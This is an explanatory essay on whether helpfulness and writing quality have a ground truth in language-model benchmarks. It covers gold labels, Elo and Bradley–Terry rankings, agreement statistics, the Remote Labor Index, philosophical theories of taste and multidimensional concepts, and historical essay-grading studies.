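# Do helpfulness and writing quality have correct answers? Ground truth and label construction in the evaluation of language models

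## What is being measured when an AI answer is scored for quality?

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Researchers and companies compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each reply. The scores usually feed a leaderboard that ranks the models. Some scoring rules are mechanical. If the task is to write a function that sorts dates, a script checks whether the function passes a set of tests. The person who chose the tests may have chosen badly, but once the tests exist, nobody's opinion affects whether the code passes.

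Much of what people want from a language model, such as an email in the right tone or an explanation that a worried patient can follow, has no such tests. For these tasks, many benchmarks rely on judges, who answer questions such as "which of these two replies is more helpful?" or "how well written is this essay?" Helpfulness and writing quality are holistic dimensions, which means that a judge considers several narrower qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, and assesses them as a whole. An engineer may ask both whether the sorting function passes its tests and whether it is good code.

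Leaderboards report sorting scores and helpfulness scores in the same form, as percentages to one decimal place. Sorting scores measure agreement with a ground truth, a correct answer for each item. It is much less clear that helpfulness has a ground truth, and the usual way of producing scores makes this uncertainty hard to see from an early stage.

### From one prompt to a leaderboard

An item is one thing to be rated, usually a prompt with one answer or with two answers to compare. Suppose a tenant asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. One model writes answer A, a firm four-paragraph letter that sets out the dates and asks for a repair within a week. Another writes answer B, three friendly sentences asking when someone can come. The benchmark's organisers hire five raters (many papers say "annotators"), show each rater both answers, and ask which is more helpful. The form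 has only two buttons, A and B, and each rater must press exactly one, which makes this a forced choice. Three raters press A and two press B.

The organisers want one label per item, so they record the majority choice, "A". Everyone who later uses the benchmark treats this gold label as the ground truth. The model that wrote A gets a win. Its score might be its share of wins over several hundred such items, and that score determines its place on the leaderboard.

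The label is also used to check AI judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of other models. Organisations increasingly use them because human raters are slow and expensive, but they first have to find out whether a judge is any good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard check, which is to collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one gold label, and measure how well the judge's ratings match those labels. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of items on which they match. An AI judge that prefers the friendly email scores a miss on the boiler item, although two of the five raters agreed with it. A judge that passes the check can then score models whose outputs none of the five raters saw.

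By the time the file says "A", the organisers have made a good many choices:

- They chose whom to ask. All five raters came from one annotator pool, perhaps crowdworkers, perhaps professional editors. Replace one A voter with someone who prefers B and the label flips.
- They chose the question. "Which would you send?" might have drawn different votes from "Which is more helpful?"
- They chose what the raters could see. Nobody told them whether the tenant had already written twice without a reply, which would favour the firm letter.
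- They chose the options. With a "tie" button on the form, one of the A voters might have pressed it, leaving two votes each.
- They chose how to combine the votes. An odd number of raters and a majority rule guarantee a winner when there are only two options.
- They chose what to keep. Once the file holds only "A", a 3–2 item looks exactly like a 5–0 item.

All of this is called label construction. Anyone building a benchmark has to make these choices somehow, and none of them is a mistake. But the "A" in the file is the outcome of a procedure, and it takes a further argument to show that A is the more helpful email.

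Some leaderboards skip the gold label. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type their own prompts, read replies from two models, and vote for one of them or declare a tie. A statistical method then turns the pile of votes into a ranking. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, set out the two usual methods. One is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each language model a strength β and assumes that

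P(model 1 beats model 2) = β₁ / (β₁ + β₂)

Fitting it means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If the five votes on the boiler email were the only data, the best-fitting strengths would be in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives the first model a 60% chance of winning the next vote. If the only data were the gold label, one win and no losses, there would be no best fit, because a larger ratio would always fit better. Real leaderboards have far more comparisons and don't have this problem, but the example shows that five votes and one majority label are different evidence.

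The other method is Elo, which comes from chess. It starts every model at the same rating and adjusts the ratings after each vote, by more when the result is surprising. With the setting Gârbacea and colleagues use, when one of two equally rated models wins, it gains 16 points and the other loses 16. The two methods share a formula for the chance of winning, in which a 400-point gap on the Elo scale corresponds to odds of ten to one.

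### Agreement between raters, and between rankings

Nobody can look up which email was more helpful, so researchers usually defend their labels by showing that raters agree. The raw percentage of agreement can flatter them. If nearly all the answers in a set are helpful, two raters who press "helpful" almost every time will agree almost every time, whether or not they read anything. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

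κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random at their own overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers, each calls 80 of them helpful, and they agree on 80. By chance, they would both say "helpful" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both say "unhelpful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. These totals mean that both raters said "helpful" on 70 answers, both said "unhelpful" on 10, and they disagreed on the other 20. Kappa is low because when one rater finds an answer unhelpful, the other agrees only half the time. If each had called half the answers helpful, the same 80% agreement would have given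 a kappa of 0.6.

Kappa compares raters. To compare two rankings of the same models, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). With no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A real example comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model it released in November 2026. Its results table reports two scores for AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work benchmark. One is based on a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria, and the other is an Elo rating.

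| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |

In the first three rows, the rubric ranks Fable 5.2 first, Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6 Astra third, while Elo swaps the top two. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Across all five models, four of the ten pairs are reversed, and tau falls to 0.2.

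Every reversed pair is close on at least one of the two scales. Opus leads Fable 5.2 by 15 Elo points, which means it wins about 52% of comparisons, and the models in the other three pairs are within a percentage point of each other on the rubric. Small errors could produce all four reversals. Still, a buyer looking for the best model for this work would choose a different one depending on which scale they used.

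### A headline figure that rests on judgement

The same table reports Remote Labor Index scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high effort setting, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The index measures how much freelance work AI can do to a professional standard, and its scores depend almost entirely on judgement. People outside the field quote it because it seems to be about jobs rather than exam questions.

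*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers. They include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An evaluator reviews these, opens the AI's version, and chooses one of three verdicts: the AI's work falls short of the professional's, so a reasonable client would refuse it; it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and the client would accept it; or it is acceptable and better overall. Three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that receive either of the two favourable verdicts.

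A project counts as automated if at least two of the three evaluators accept the work, so a split verdict is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fail professional standards, particularly in design. They settled on a holistic verdict and told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, to keep personal taste out of it. That instruction narrows the question, and because real clients accept and refuse work every day, an evaluator's answer can be right or wrong. But no client takes part, so the evaluators have to guess how an imaginary one would react.

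Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time for the automation rate, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. When they published, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so nearly all of the agreement was about failures. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If each evaluator rejected 95% of the work, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be about 0.41. If each rejected 97%, kappa would be about 0.04. The evaluators' actual rejection rates may differ from these examples, but the examples show that 94.4% raw agreement is compatible with very different values of kappa.

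The evaluators were not necessarily careless, since many of the early failures were obvious. Corrupted files or similar faults affected 17.6% of the deliverables, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. But obvious failures are the first to disappear as models improve. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, chance agreement is only about 52%, so 94.4% agreement would now be impressive, with a kappa of 0.88. There is no reason to assume that agreement has stayed that high, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

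Evaluators also made a comparison that may be harder, between the work of two AI agents, and could answer "first", "second" or "equal". They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random choice, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. They chose opposite agents only 5.9% of the time, so most of the disagreement was over whether there was a difference worth recording.

The score also depends heavily on whether the judge is a person. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that created the index with the company Scale AI, describes building an AI judge for it in an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its staff adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human evaluators had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they had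 passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge could be misled by one GPT-5.5 project, which included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made by an image generator, but a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that, and the AI judge could not reliably operate the software needed to do that.

The Center's table of these results labels the column of human judgments "ground truth". That label seems fair for the bathroom, because the picture either came from the 3D model or it didn't, and the people who looked were right. The label is harder to justify for a competent logo on which the evaluators split two to one.

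Anthropic's table does not identify who judged the work behind the 41.3% figure, and leaves the method to a separate technical document. For the index in general, Scale's research arm runs the human evaluations. Its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, states that the automation rate has no confidence interval. With about 240 projects, sampling alone would create an uncertainty of roughly six percentage points on either side of 41.3%, and disagreement among evaluators adds more.

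The same model can look much worse when judged by a different standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her own organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and asked whether the work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six models met it, including Fable 5.2. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed as well as the standard. But "acceptable to a reasonable client" and "up to our standard for staff" are both sensible definitions of "good work", and the researchers had to choose one before they could score anything.

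## Can a judgement of overall quality be correct or incorrect?

When three raters pick the firm email about the boiler and two pick the friendly one, somebody may have got it wrong. But people disagree about quality for at least four reasons, and the majority label means something different in each case.

One reason is error. A rater skims the firm letter, misses that it gives the wrong date for the breakdown, and votes for it. In this case there may well be a correct answer. The rater would change the vote after a second look, and more careful raters would produce better labels.

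Another source of disagreement is ambiguity, which here means that the item omits something raters need to know, such as whether the tenant has written before. Raters who imagine different histories may each be right about the case they imagine. Adding the missing fact would end the disagreement, but counting votes would not, because the raters are judging different cases.

Raters may also disagree because terms like "well written" are vague. Nobody can name the number of spelling mistakes at which an email stops being well written, so two raters who count the same mistakes in an email may still disagree about whether it qualifies.

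Lastly, a disagreement may be what philosophers call faultless, meaning that people give conflicting verdicts and nobody is mistaken. Suppose both raters know the tenant's whole history and have read both emails closely, but one cares more about firmness and the other about staying on good terms with the landlord. If neither is wrong, more votes will show how common each preference is but not which email is better. Philosophers dispute whether faultless disagreement is possible, and most of their examples concern taste in food.

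### Realism, contextualism and relativism about taste

Bob thinks aubergines are tasty and Margaret thinks they are not. In *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Palmira sets out the conditions for this to be a real disagreement without fault. Neither person can have made an error, and this must be because both their beliefs are true, not just because they formed them sensibly. They must also disagree about a proposition, which one accepts and the other rejects. These conditions are hard to meet together, because if a claim is true, its denial should be false. Palmira argues that none of the three main theories meets them all.

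Realists hold that aubergines are either tasty or not, regardless of who is judging. This makes Bob and Margaret's disagreement easy to understand, but it means one of them must be wrong. Realism is the most convenient view for a benchmark, because every item has a ground truth, and when raters disagree, some of them are wrong. The main objection is that nothing seems to make either side wrong. Realism is more plausible for writing than for aubergines, because a reader who dislikes an essay can point to a contradiction in its argument. But two readers can accept all the same reasons and weigh them differently. A realist then has to explain why one weighting is correct.

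Contextualists hold that "tasty" contains a hidden reference to somebody's standard. In the simplest version, Bob means "tasty to me", Margaret means "not tasty to me", and both are right. Each of the five votes on the boiler emails would then be true of the person who cast it, and the majority label would be a survey result. But on this account Bob and Margaret no longer disagree. If Bob says "I like aubergines", Margaret can't sensibly reply "No, I don't." Palmira considers one possible repair, which is that each speaker assumes the other shares their standard. That may explain why they argue, but their two claims are still compatible.

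Capraru's *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste* offers a different solution. When Amelie and Bernoulli argue about bittersweet chocolate, they should be judged by a joint standard, under which the chocolate is tasty only if both of them find it tasty, and not tasty only if neither does. Since they differ, it is neither tasty nor not tasty by that standard, and both claims are false. If two people both like the chocolate, "it's tasty" is true, and also useful to them as advice. If the standard is extended to a panel, a unanimous label is true and a split label is false, so both "A" and "B" would be false for the boiler item. But a rule this strict suits two friends choosing chocolate better than a panel of 500, where one eccentric rater could make almost every label false.

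Relativists hold that Bob accepts and Margaret rejects the same claim, "aubergines are tasty", and that its truth depends on the standard of whoever assesses it. A label would then be correct relative to a standard, and a benchmark would have to name that standard before it could have a ground truth. Palmira objects that Margaret assesses Bob's belief by her own standard, on which it is false, so from her perspective Bob is still mistaken. Capraru adds that if both speakers understood that the claim was true for one and false for the other, it is hard to see what they would still be arguing about. Relativists therefore have to assume that people don't fully understand their own words, but contextualists can then make the same assumption.

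Of these theories, only realism supports the usual gold label, and a realist has to explain what makes one weighting correct.

### Hume's good critics

Benchmark organisers who replace crowdworkers with screened experts are doing something close to what the philosopher David Hume proposed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume thought that beauty depends on how people respond to things, but that some responses are better than others. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, notice small differences, are practised, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice.

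Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to show that some people perceive more than others. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other finds it good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The main objection is that most essays have no equivalent of the key at the bottom of the barrel, which confirmed the tasters' judgement. If we recognise good critics by their admiration for good writing, we need to know which writing is good before we can choose the critics. Hume could answer that we can check practice and freedom from prejudice separately. That helps, but critics who pass may still disagree with one another, and later critics may disagree with them. Hume himself thought it absurd to treat John Bunyan as Joseph Addison's equal, and many later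 critics have ranked Bunyan higher.

Hume also accepted that good critics can differ blamelessly because of their temperament or the customs of their age and country. For example, a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. So his proposal supports using expert judgement as the label where good critics agree, but not taking a majority vote where they differ for blameless reasons, which may happen if readers of essays belong to schools that value different things.

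### Three essays, two dimensions

People can break a judgement of overall quality into parts and often agree about the parts, which may not be true of judgements about aubergines. Philosophers call concepts with this structure multidimensional. The leading example in D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* is "healthy". Suzy may have a better heart than Bill but worse joints, and whether she is healthier overall depends on how the two combine.

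Suppose everyone agrees on the following marks out of ten for three essays:

| Essay | Ideas | Mechanics (spelling, grammar, punctuation) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to ideas, between 0 and 1. The overall score is

w × ideas + (1 − w) × mechanics

This gives A a score of 4 + 4w, B a score of 7 − 2w and C a score of 3 + w. A beats B only if w is greater than one half. A reader who gives ideas 60% of the weight scores A at 6.4 and B at 5.8. A reader who gives them 40% scores A at 5.6 and B at 6.2. The two readers rank A and B in opposite orders even though they have the same information about both essays.

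C is lower than A and B on both dimensions, so it ranks below them whatever the weights. If a reader puts C first, there has been an error that personal priorities can't explain. Two of the three comparisons have a correct answer even if no weighting is better than any other. The A–B case therefore doesn't show that quality is just a matter of opinion.

To answer a yes-or-no question such as "is this essay good?", someone has to choose a pass mark as well as the weights. With a pass mark of 6, A passes only if ideas carry at least half the weight, and B passes only if they carry at most half. C fails under every weighting.

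The historian of science Thomas Kuhn doubted that there is one right way to weight the criteria for judging scientific theories. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer Kassem (2026) recounts that Kuhn observed that scientists share criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but interpret and weight them differently, and concluded that different choices can be equally rational. If scientists can rationally disagree despite sharing criteria, essay markers presumably can too.

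### Arrow's theorem, with dimensions in place of voters

Perhaps there is a way to combine the dimensions that avoids the argument over weights. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied a similar problem in 1951, when he asked how to combine the preferences of many people into one ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden replace the people with dimensions. In their version, Vᵢ(x) is the score of object x on dimension i, and a combining rule turns all these scores into one overall ranking. They list six conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

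| Condition | What it requires | What giving it up allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal Scale Non-Comparability | Only the order of the objects on each dimension matters. The ranking stays the same if any strictly increasing function, possibly a different one for each dimension, transforms the scores | Weighted sums, if differences on separate dimensions are comparable |
| Weak Ordering Outputs | Every object is at least as good as itself. The ranking is complete: for any x and y, x is at least as good as y or the reverse. It is also transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z | Rankings with gaps, or rankings that go round in circles |
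| Unrestricted Domain | The rule gives a ranking for every logically possible set of scores | Rules that work only for some combinations of scores |
| Weak Pareto | If Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) on every dimension, x ranks above y | An essay that is worse in every respect need not rank lower |
| Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives | If two sets of scores agree about x and agree about y on every dimension, they lead to the same ranking of x and y | A third essay can change the order of the first two |
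| Non-Dictatorship | There is no dimension i such that x ranks above y whenever Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) | One dimension settles everything except its own ties |

Arrow's theorem, in this form, is that no rule meets all six when there are finitely many dimensions and a finite number of objects, at least three. The standard proof shows that the other five conditions force one dimension to become a dictator. The main step needs three essays, X, Y and Z, and three dimensions:

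| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | X | Y | Z |
| Organisation | Y | Z | X |
| Mechanics | Z | X | Y |

Suppose an essay that is ahead on both ideas and organisation always wins overall. Then Y beats Z. If X also beats Z, its lead on ideas has outweighed Z's lead on the other two dimensions. If X doesn't beat Z, then Z is at least as good as X. Since Y beats Z, Y also beats X by transitivity, so Y's lead on organisation has outweighed X's lead on the other two dimensions.

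The rule may use only the order of the two essays on each dimension, so it must give the same result whenever that pattern recurs. A similar argument shows that the dimension that prevailed does so for every pair of essays. The proof starts with all the dimensions together, which always prevail by Weak Pareto, and repeats the step until only one dimension is left.

Under majority rule, the essay that is ahead on more dimensions wins. In the same table, X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so each comparison has a clear winner but no essay is best overall.

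D'Ambrosio and Hedden find Weak Pareto almost beyond dispute, and dictatorship implausible for most concepts. For example, nobody thinks the slightest advantage in ideas outweighs any amount of bad grammar. Restricting the domain to realistic combinations of scores doesn't help much, because weaker versions of the unrestricted domain condition also lead to impossibility results.

Giving up Independence has the odd effect that replacing one essay can change the ranking of two others that haven't changed. For example, a points system could give each essay one point for every essay it beats on each dimension. Among A, B and C, essays A and B tie with three points each. If C is replaced with an essay that scores 6 for ideas and 3 for mechanics, A still has three points, but B drops to two and ranks below A, because the new essay has better ideas than B.

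Two main options remain. The first is to leave some pairs unranked. One such rule counts x as at least as good as y only if x is at least as good on every dimension. Under this rule, A and B are both better than C, but neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that this rule leaves far too many pairs unranked. For example, an essay with 10 for ideas and 6 for mechanics would not be better than one with 2 for ideas and 7 for mechanics.

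The second way out is to use more information than the order on each dimension, as a weighted sum does. If only the order of the marks for ideas meant anything, raising A's 8 to a 10 without changing that order should not affect the overall result. But at equal weights, it turns a tie at 6 into a 7 to 6 win for A. The weighted sum therefore makes sense only if a three-point gap for ideas is a definite amount that a marker can compare with a three-point gap for mechanics.

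Even then, the conditions do not determine the weights or the formula. If zero is a meaningful point on each scale, multiplying the scores instead of adding them is another option. With equal weights, the products are 32 for A and 35 for B, so B wins, whereas adding gave a tie. Under multiplication, A wins only if ideas carry more than about 54% of the weight. C still loses to both.

Real quality judgements may also mix kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish ordinal scales, which give only an order; interval scales such as Celsius, on which differences can be compared; and ratio scales such as mass, which have a true zero. An answer's length in words is on a ratio scale, while its originality may be only ordinal. A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to rule out any sensible way to combine such dimensions.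 If dimensions fall into groups that cannot be compared with each other, then under conditions similar to Arrow's, one group alone determines the whole ranking, and the others cannot even break ties.

Hedden and Nebel think the theorem rests on a confusion about units. If all the numbers for length double, either the objects are twice as long or somebody has switched from inches to half-inches. An overall ranking should stay the same when only the units change, but it may change when the objects do. Once the scores are stated with their units, the condition that causes the problem loses most of its appeal. Many rules for combining scores then become available, though Hedden and Nebel don't defend any one of them as correct.

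So the mathematics does not show that overall quality is meaningless. D'Ambrosio and Hedden ask how many combining rules are admissible in a given context, meaning that the context does not clearly rule them out. If there are none, the concept of overall quality is incoherent, and if there is only one, every comparison is determinate. They tentatively think that there are usually several, in which case a comparison is determinately true if it holds under all of them and indeterminate if they conflict. On that account, "A is better than C" can be a gold label, but "A is better than B" cannot be one unless the context narrows the weights.

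The realist's one remaining option is to hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, a view compatible with D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework. A and B would then have a correct order, but a benchmark could not use it because no panel could find out what it was.

### The zone between better and worse

The philosopher John Broome devised a way to test whether two things are tied when neither is determinately better than the other. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) illustrates the test with a line of churches, running from a plain chapel to St Peter's in Rome, each of which is compared with Stonehenge. Broome thinks that the chapel is less impressive than Stonehenge and St Peter's is more impressive, but that for some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, there is no determinate answer. He calls this part of the line the zone of indeterminacy.

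The essays can be lined up in the same way by holding A's mark for mechanics at 4 and varying its mark for ideas. If any weight for ideas from 40% to 60% is reasonable, A is worse than B under every reasonable weighting when its mark for ideas is below 7, and better under every one when it is above 9.5. Between those marks, A is better under some reasonable weightings and worse under others. A's actual mark of 8 is in this zone.

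If A's ideas improve slightly, raising their mark from 8 to 8.5, the new version of A is clearly better than the old one. If the old version had been exactly as good as B, the new one would have to be better than B. But 8.5 is still inside the zone, and a reader who gives ideas 40% of the weight still prefers B. So the old version and B were not determinately equal. A rater who presses "tie" on such a pair may mean "equally good" or "I can't rank these", and only the first implies that a small improvement to one response would make it better than the other.

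Philosophers disagree about what is true inside the zone, and this affects which options a rating form needs. On the traditional view in economics, the statements "A is better", "B is better" and "A and B are equal" are all false. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". On either view the pair has a correct answer, but a form with only "A", "B" and "equal" omits it. If the zone is a matter of vagueness, as Broome holds, none of the three statements has to be simply true or false, and adding a fourth option wouldn't provide a correct answer.

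One objection to the traditional view is that it gives the zone a sharp boundary. An essay with 9.5 for ideas would fall inside and one with 9.51 outside, and it is hard to believe that "better" works like that. Chang's argument assumes that a tiny improvement can't make two comparable things incomparable. Piggins and Salles reply that this resembles the puzzle in which adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap. If "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument fails for the same reason the heap argument does.

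Broome's argument for vagueness relies on the principle that A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B. Others reject this principle, and Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without it. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts that vagueness has to replace the alternatives, and offers a model in which some pairs can't be ranked and some comparisons are also vague. The debate is unsettled, but on all these views, forcing a choice of "A" or "B" for the pair produces a label that the essays themselves don't justify.

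### When graders share an opinion but not a scale

So far everyone has agreed on the marks. Often organisers collect only grades, and raters can then give different grades even when they agree about the work. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* gives the example of two job candidates who have each taken two tests. One grader, Mr Easy, requires only 60% for a B, while another, Ms Measly, requires at least 85% and may give a D for 65%.

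| Candidate | Mr Easy's test | Ms Measly's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D | 76.5% |

An employer who sees only the grades will choose Jack, who has two Bs, over Jill, who has a B and a D. If the graders averaged their scores, they would choose Jill. The grades don't show her 26-point lead on one of the tests. Neither grader has misjudged anything, but they have different thresholds.

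Morreau calls a rule for combining grades sound if its rankings are sure to match the graders' combined underlying judgements, given what is known about their thresholds. Sound rules can exist when all the graders use the same known thresholds. When nothing is known about the thresholds, a grader's grades show only the order in which that grader ranks the items, and Arrow's theorem applies again. In that case, no rule for grading three or more items is sound if it meets grading versions of Arrow's conditions. This holds however one combines the underlying judgements, provided the comparison of any two items depends only on judgements of those two.

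That is an extreme case, and organisers can do a lot to avoid it. Expert panels use model examples, calibration meetings and checklists to help their members apply similar thresholds. Morreau thinks this is realistic for a small panel but not for an electorate, and a large crowd of raters who never meet is probably more like an electorate. It is also hard to tell from the grades whether two people disagree about the work or about what "good" means.

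Graders can sometimes rank essays more accurately when their thresholds differ. If every grader gives a B to anything between 60% and 80%, essays worth 65% and 75% get the same grade. A grader with a boundary at 70% gives them different grades. In *Supergrading*, Morreau (2020) develops a method that uses such differences, and shows that a group with diverse standards can rank more accurately than a more uniform group of individually better graders. Different thresholds are a problem mainly when whoever combines the grades treats the thresholds as identical.

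### Does a stated purpose settle the weights?

A natural reply is that people always judge a text's quality relative to its purpose and its reader. On this view, raters who are told what a text is for will give each criterion the right weight.

This is partly right, because a purpose can settle a comparison without fixing an exact weight. Suppose the essay is for admission to a philosophy course, and any weight for ideas between 60% and 80% would be reasonable. A beats B throughout that range, so the comparison has a correct answer even though no single weight is correct. If the essay is a writing sample for a proofreading job, the range might be 20% to 40%, and B wins throughout. For a general school prize, the range might be 40% to 60%, and the purpose doesn't determine which essay is better. Whether a purpose is enough also depends on the pair of essays. An essay with 10 for ideas and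 4 for mechanics would beat B even for the school prize.

Some purposes even let an evaluator replace the question with a factual one. "Which email is more likely to get the boiler repaired within a week?" has an answer, though finding it may take an experiment. But this question is narrower than "Which email is more helpful?" If the tenant also wants the lease renewed in the spring, somebody has to weigh a quick repair against the landlord's goodwill.

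Hedden and Nebel discuss a related case from Morreau, who suggested that simplicity might count for more in physics than in ecology. They suspect that when weights seem to change with the subject, we haven't yet found the fundamental dimensions. By the same reasoning, spelling may matter more in a job application than in a diary because the fundamental dimension is whether the reader will trust the writer. That would explain why the purpose changes the weights, but we would still need weights because trust is only one of the things a job application has to achieve.

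The reply is weakest for general-purpose leaderboards, whose users have different purposes. An organiser can still choose one purpose, or announce that ideas count for 60% and mechanics for 40%. Under that rule A scores 6.4 and B scores 5.8, so a rater who is applying it and ranks B first has made an error. A reader can still prefer B without being mistaken.

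## How far do experts agree about writing quality and helpfulness?

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examined how educated people disagree about writing when left to themselves. The researchers worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs American college entrance exams, and the study was a step towards getting admissions readers to agree more closely. They asked 53 people to sort the same 300 papers, by college freshmen of widely varying ability, into nine grades, and deliberately set no shared standard. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

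No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. A correlation is 1 if two readers' grades rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Unlike kappa, it is not affected by differences in generosity, so two readers' grades correlate perfectly even if one reader always marks two grades lower than the other.

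The 94%, though more shocking than the correlation, depends heavily on the number of readers, since three readers could never give a paper more than three different grades. If the grades had an overall standard deviation of about two points, a correlation of 0.31 would leave a standard deviation of about 1.7 points among the readers of a single paper, and 53 such readers would usually give it seven or eight different grades. So the 94% is roughly what one would expect from the correlation.

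The correlation is easier to interpret. Each grade can be treated as the sum of a response common to all readers and one peculiar to the reader. If the common response is equally strong in every reader, the correlation between two readers' grades is the share of the variation it accounts for, here about 31%. That fits the researchers' conclusion that more than half the variation was random or personal to one reader, though they also found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit.

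Between the common core and the personal quirks, they found five "schools of thought". The method was factor analysis, which usually groups test questions that the same people tend to get right. Here it grouped readers who tended to favour the same papers. Readers in the five schools gave special weight to:

- ideas, including their relevance, development and persuasiveness
- form, meaning organisation and analysis
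- flavour, meaning style, interest and sincerity
- mechanics
- wording, the choice and arrangement of words.

These look much like the different weightings described in the last section, although a reader who cares most about ideas may still notice bad spelling. The exact number of schools is less certain. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had already tried the same method on 20 readers and 38 essays. They too found a large common factor, but only three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance.

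Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. This could happen if the common core has more influence on English teachers' grades than on other readers'. If the core accounted for 36% of the variation in a teacher's grades and 25% in an executive's, two executives' grades would correlate at 0.25, but an executive's and a teacher's would correlate at 0.30, the square root of 0.36 × 0.25. The teachers' grades would then be good predictors of other readers' judgments, but that wouldn't settle whether those judgments were right.

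### What training and extra readings did

Two years later, ETS had to grade about 80,000 essays in a week. Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964), in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*, used a sample of 125 papers to measure how consistently the 145 readers had graded. Students had 20 minutes to write the essay, and readers were told to judge it as a whole. The reliability of a single reading, roughly the correlation to expect between two readers, averaged 0.41. Each candidate's score was the sum of two readings, which had a reliability of 0.577.

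The gain from a second reading is close to what a standard formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, predicts. If one reading has reliability r, the total of k readings has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.41 and k = 2, the formula gives 0.58. Four readings would give about 0.74, and it would take 13 to reach 0.90. The uncontrolled readers of 1961 had an r of only 0.31, but if all 53 graded every paper, their average would still be very stable, at 0.96.

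That 0.96 would mean that another 53 readers from the same six fields would probably produce almost the same averages. If half the readers favour ideas and half favour mechanics, the averages will weight the two about equally. A pool with more lawyers might weight them differently, with equally reliable averages. Extra readings average out individual quirks but not the preferences of the pool as a whole.

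Some of the disagreement was error. On the last day of the 1963 reading, the reliability of a single judgement fell to 0.26, a drop that a sudden change in the readers' standards for good writing is unlikely to explain. Coffman and colleagues concluded that the readers had probably relaxed as they neared the end.

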